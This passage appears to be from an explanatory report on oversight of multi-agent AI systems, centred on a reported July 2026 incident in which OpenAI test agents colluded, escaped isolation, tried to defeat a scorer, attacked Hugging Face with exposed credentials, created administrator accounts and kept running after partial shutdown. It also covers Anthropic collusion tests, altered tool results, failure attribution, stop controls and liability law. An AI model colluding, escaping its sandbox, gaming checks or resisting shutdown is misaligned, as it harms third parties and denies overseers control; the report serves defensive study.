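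Banning private messages is therefore not enough to keep sellers from coordinating. Anthropic did not test a group of different models, which could also have copied prices from the list. Anthropic calls the matching collusion, but equal prices don't prove collusion, because sellers that keep undercutting one another can end up at the same low price. Anthropic does not report how far the prices were above cost.

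Similar agents don't always cooperate. In another Anthropic experiment, agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other, although both do better if neither does. Although they could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Training also affects whether agents collude. Anderson reports that Claude formed illegal cartels in a simulated market after training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

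### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A much larger case of collusion occurred during OpenAI's safety tests in July 2026. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

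Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, passed this belief on to one another, and put enormous effort into defeating a check that OpenAI was not using.

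The agents got out of their isolated environment, used login details that people had exposed online, and ran their own code inside Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI reports that the agents obtained more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents.

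The incident fits Hubinger's concern about copies. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

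If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the probability that none would do so would have been about six in a million. Either every agent's chance was far below 1%, or their decisions were closely linked.

The incident is also a warning for Drexler's proposal. The agents worked together even though they had different tasks and about 5% of them ran on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But the incident isn't a fair test of the proposal, because both models came from OpenAI, which trains its leading models to cooperate with other agents and had given none of these agents a reward for exposing cheating. Some agents also said they had no way to report it. Drexler's conditions would require independently trained checkers with an easy way to report cheating and a reason to do so.

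Dissent had some effect. One agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, which the group then dropped. Simon (2026) argues in *The Crowd in the Machine* that such cases make it misleading to treat the group as a single actor. He compares the incident with an earlier one involving OpenAI agents that were supposed to have read-only internet access. Those agents made about 17,000 edits to a disused programming wiki, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions.

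Anthropic's Mythos 5 has also colluded. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. He recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family. The investigation of the OpenAI incident lacked this safeguard, because Wijk and colleagues analysed most of the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

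### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

After a failure, an operator needs to know which agent made the decisive mistake and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether language models could identify both from failure records of 127 multi-agent systems. It defined the decisive mistake as the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

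Redundancy makes it harder to assign responsibility, and better models can't solve this problem. Suppose three reviewers approve a faulty login change, and two approvals are enough to release it. Correcting any one reviewer still leaves two approvals, so nobody made the decisive mistake if that means a mistake whose correction would have prevented the release. Under a different test from law and philosophy, an action counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Each approval passes this test because any two approvals are enough to release the change and one is not. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a mathematical paper on responsibility in groups of people and AI agents, uses a condition based on this test.

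In the OpenAI incident, one agent asked the group for access to Hugging Face, a second found working login details, and a third gained deeper access and began directing others. But several agents made the same discoveries independently, so removing any one of them might only have delayed the attack.

Establishing who had written a message was easier. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. This estimate measures how complete the records were, not how accurately anyone could identify the cause of the attack.

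Agents had also altered tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, although every case the investigators found was a small test. Agents could post under any name, and one accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. An operator can reduce these problems by having a separate program record each agent's identity, messages and tool calls where the agents cannot change them.

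The amount of material is another obstacle. In six days, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, and their analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch.

### More models to test, update and audit

Using different models makes testing harder. Suppose three reviewers run on the same model, and the supplier offers two versions. If all three change version together, the operator has two configurations to test. If each reviewer uses a different supplier's model, and each supplier offers two versions, there are eight (2³) possible configurations. With five reviewers there are 32.

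Updates add to the operator's testing work. If a supplier updates its model four times a year, an operator using only that model has four occasions to retest the system. With three models from three such suppliers, the operator has twelve, and each update can change how the new version works with the other two models. A test of how well one model checks another's work applies only to that pair.

An operator can keep the models at fixed versions and update them on a schedule, so it has to test only the combinations it will use. But this delays security fixes, and suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. One advantage of a mixed system is that a faulty update reaches only some of the agents. With a single model, the operator can get the same benefit by updating one reviewer first.

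Audits also become more complicated, because suppliers may keep different logs, reveal different details about training and respond to incidents at different speeds. An auditor who can inspect only two of three models can't rule out that the third is misleading them. Two well-chosen models may therefore be easier to oversee than five, even if five would share slightly fewer errors.

### Stopping a system built to keep going

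Spare agents that keep a job running after a crash can also keep it running when an operator tries to stop it. Suppose an operator has a 95% chance of finding and stopping each of 20 agents, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a remaining agent can start more agents, the system may recover even if the operator misses only one.

Similarly, on 12 July a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including the main coordinators, stopped at about the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. Activity fell sharply, but other agents continued and, according to OpenAI's timeline, were downloading private source code more than 23 hours later.

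A complete stop has at least four requirements, and the OpenAI incident provides an example of each.

| Requirement | Why it matters | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A full list of members | The operator can't stop an agent it doesn't know about | OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, then found another version on 29 July |
| Control over starting new agents | New agents can replace those the operator stops | Tests resumed on 7 July after an earlier security breach, and agents set up a new message board the next day |
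| Permissions the operator can cancel | Agents may keep or create other ways in | Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| Cleared shared memory | A new agent can continue from an old one's notes | On 19 July, agents using a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access |

The list of a group's members has to include more than its agents. Some agents left small programs running to send the group information after the agents had finished. One agent, running low on its computing budget, passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent went on to direct much of the group's work, so stopping the first agent after the handover would not have stopped its project.

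As in the recovery from an attack described earlier, the operator should stop the agents and cancel their permissions before dealing with shared memory, because agents that are still running could write their notes back.

Clearing memory does not remove what a model has learned. OpenAI replaced the software store after an outage in early July, which erased the old message board. But it had trained the research model while agents were using unauthorised message boards, and it later found that training had rewarded some of this communication. This probably made it easier for agents to think of building a new board. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

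A system can make stopping the default by giving agents permissions that expire after a few minutes. A separate program renews them as long as the operator allows the job to continue. If the operator withdraws approval, or the program fails, every agent loses access, whichever company's model it uses. This makes the system somewhat less reliable, because a broken renewal program stops the whole job. The system also has to stop safely, for example by finishing or reversing a payment already under way.

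Stop controls also need to be redundant, with no shared weakness. If two controls depend on the same administrator account, an agent that takes over the account can disable them both. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from the incident and calls for several independent controls.

Someone also has to decide to use shutdown controls. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to unusual activity by its test agents, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Under its new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to stop tests by type of agent or task, and to end them automatically if nobody responds.

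### Who answers for a group of agents

Responsibility can be hard to divide even when investigators know what happened. *The Accountability Horizon* considers rules under which a participant bears responsibility only if it affected the outcome, and only up to the extent that it could have known about that outcome. If those caps are 30% for the operator and 20% for each of two suppliers, they total 70%, and the remaining 30% of the responsibility is unassigned. The paper proves that once a group's combined autonomy passes a threshold, no division can follow both rules and assign all the responsibility in meaningful shares.

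The law can close this gap by making someone pay for more than their share of the damage. The European Union's Product Liability Directive does this for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. This would help someone who can't tell which agent failed. However, only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not cover a company in Hugging Face's position.

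Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. When a system has several suppliers, they are therefore likely to argue about how much each contributed to the harm.

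The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, to let people interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. If a company sells a group of agents as one high-risk system, a button that stops only some of them would probably not be enough. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 for most uses.

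The AI Act also defines who counts as the provider when several companies are involved. A company that combines other firms' models into a high-risk system and sells it under its own name has the main duties. It needs written agreements with its suppliers covering the information and technical access required to meet those duties. A customer who substantially modifies such a system can become its provider. None of these laws has separate rules for groups of agents.

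Official guidance is more specific about agents but often voluntary. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit agents' access to tools and data, require human approval at important points, and divide responsibilities clearly among the companies involved.

In the OpenAI incident, login details that users had exposed and flaws in other companies' software contributed to the harm. But OpenAI chose the tests, ran the agents and could stop them, so responsibility was clearer than it would be for a customer combining agents from three suppliers. That customer's contracts should specify who keeps the logs, who must report an incident, and who can stop every agent without the other companies' agreement.
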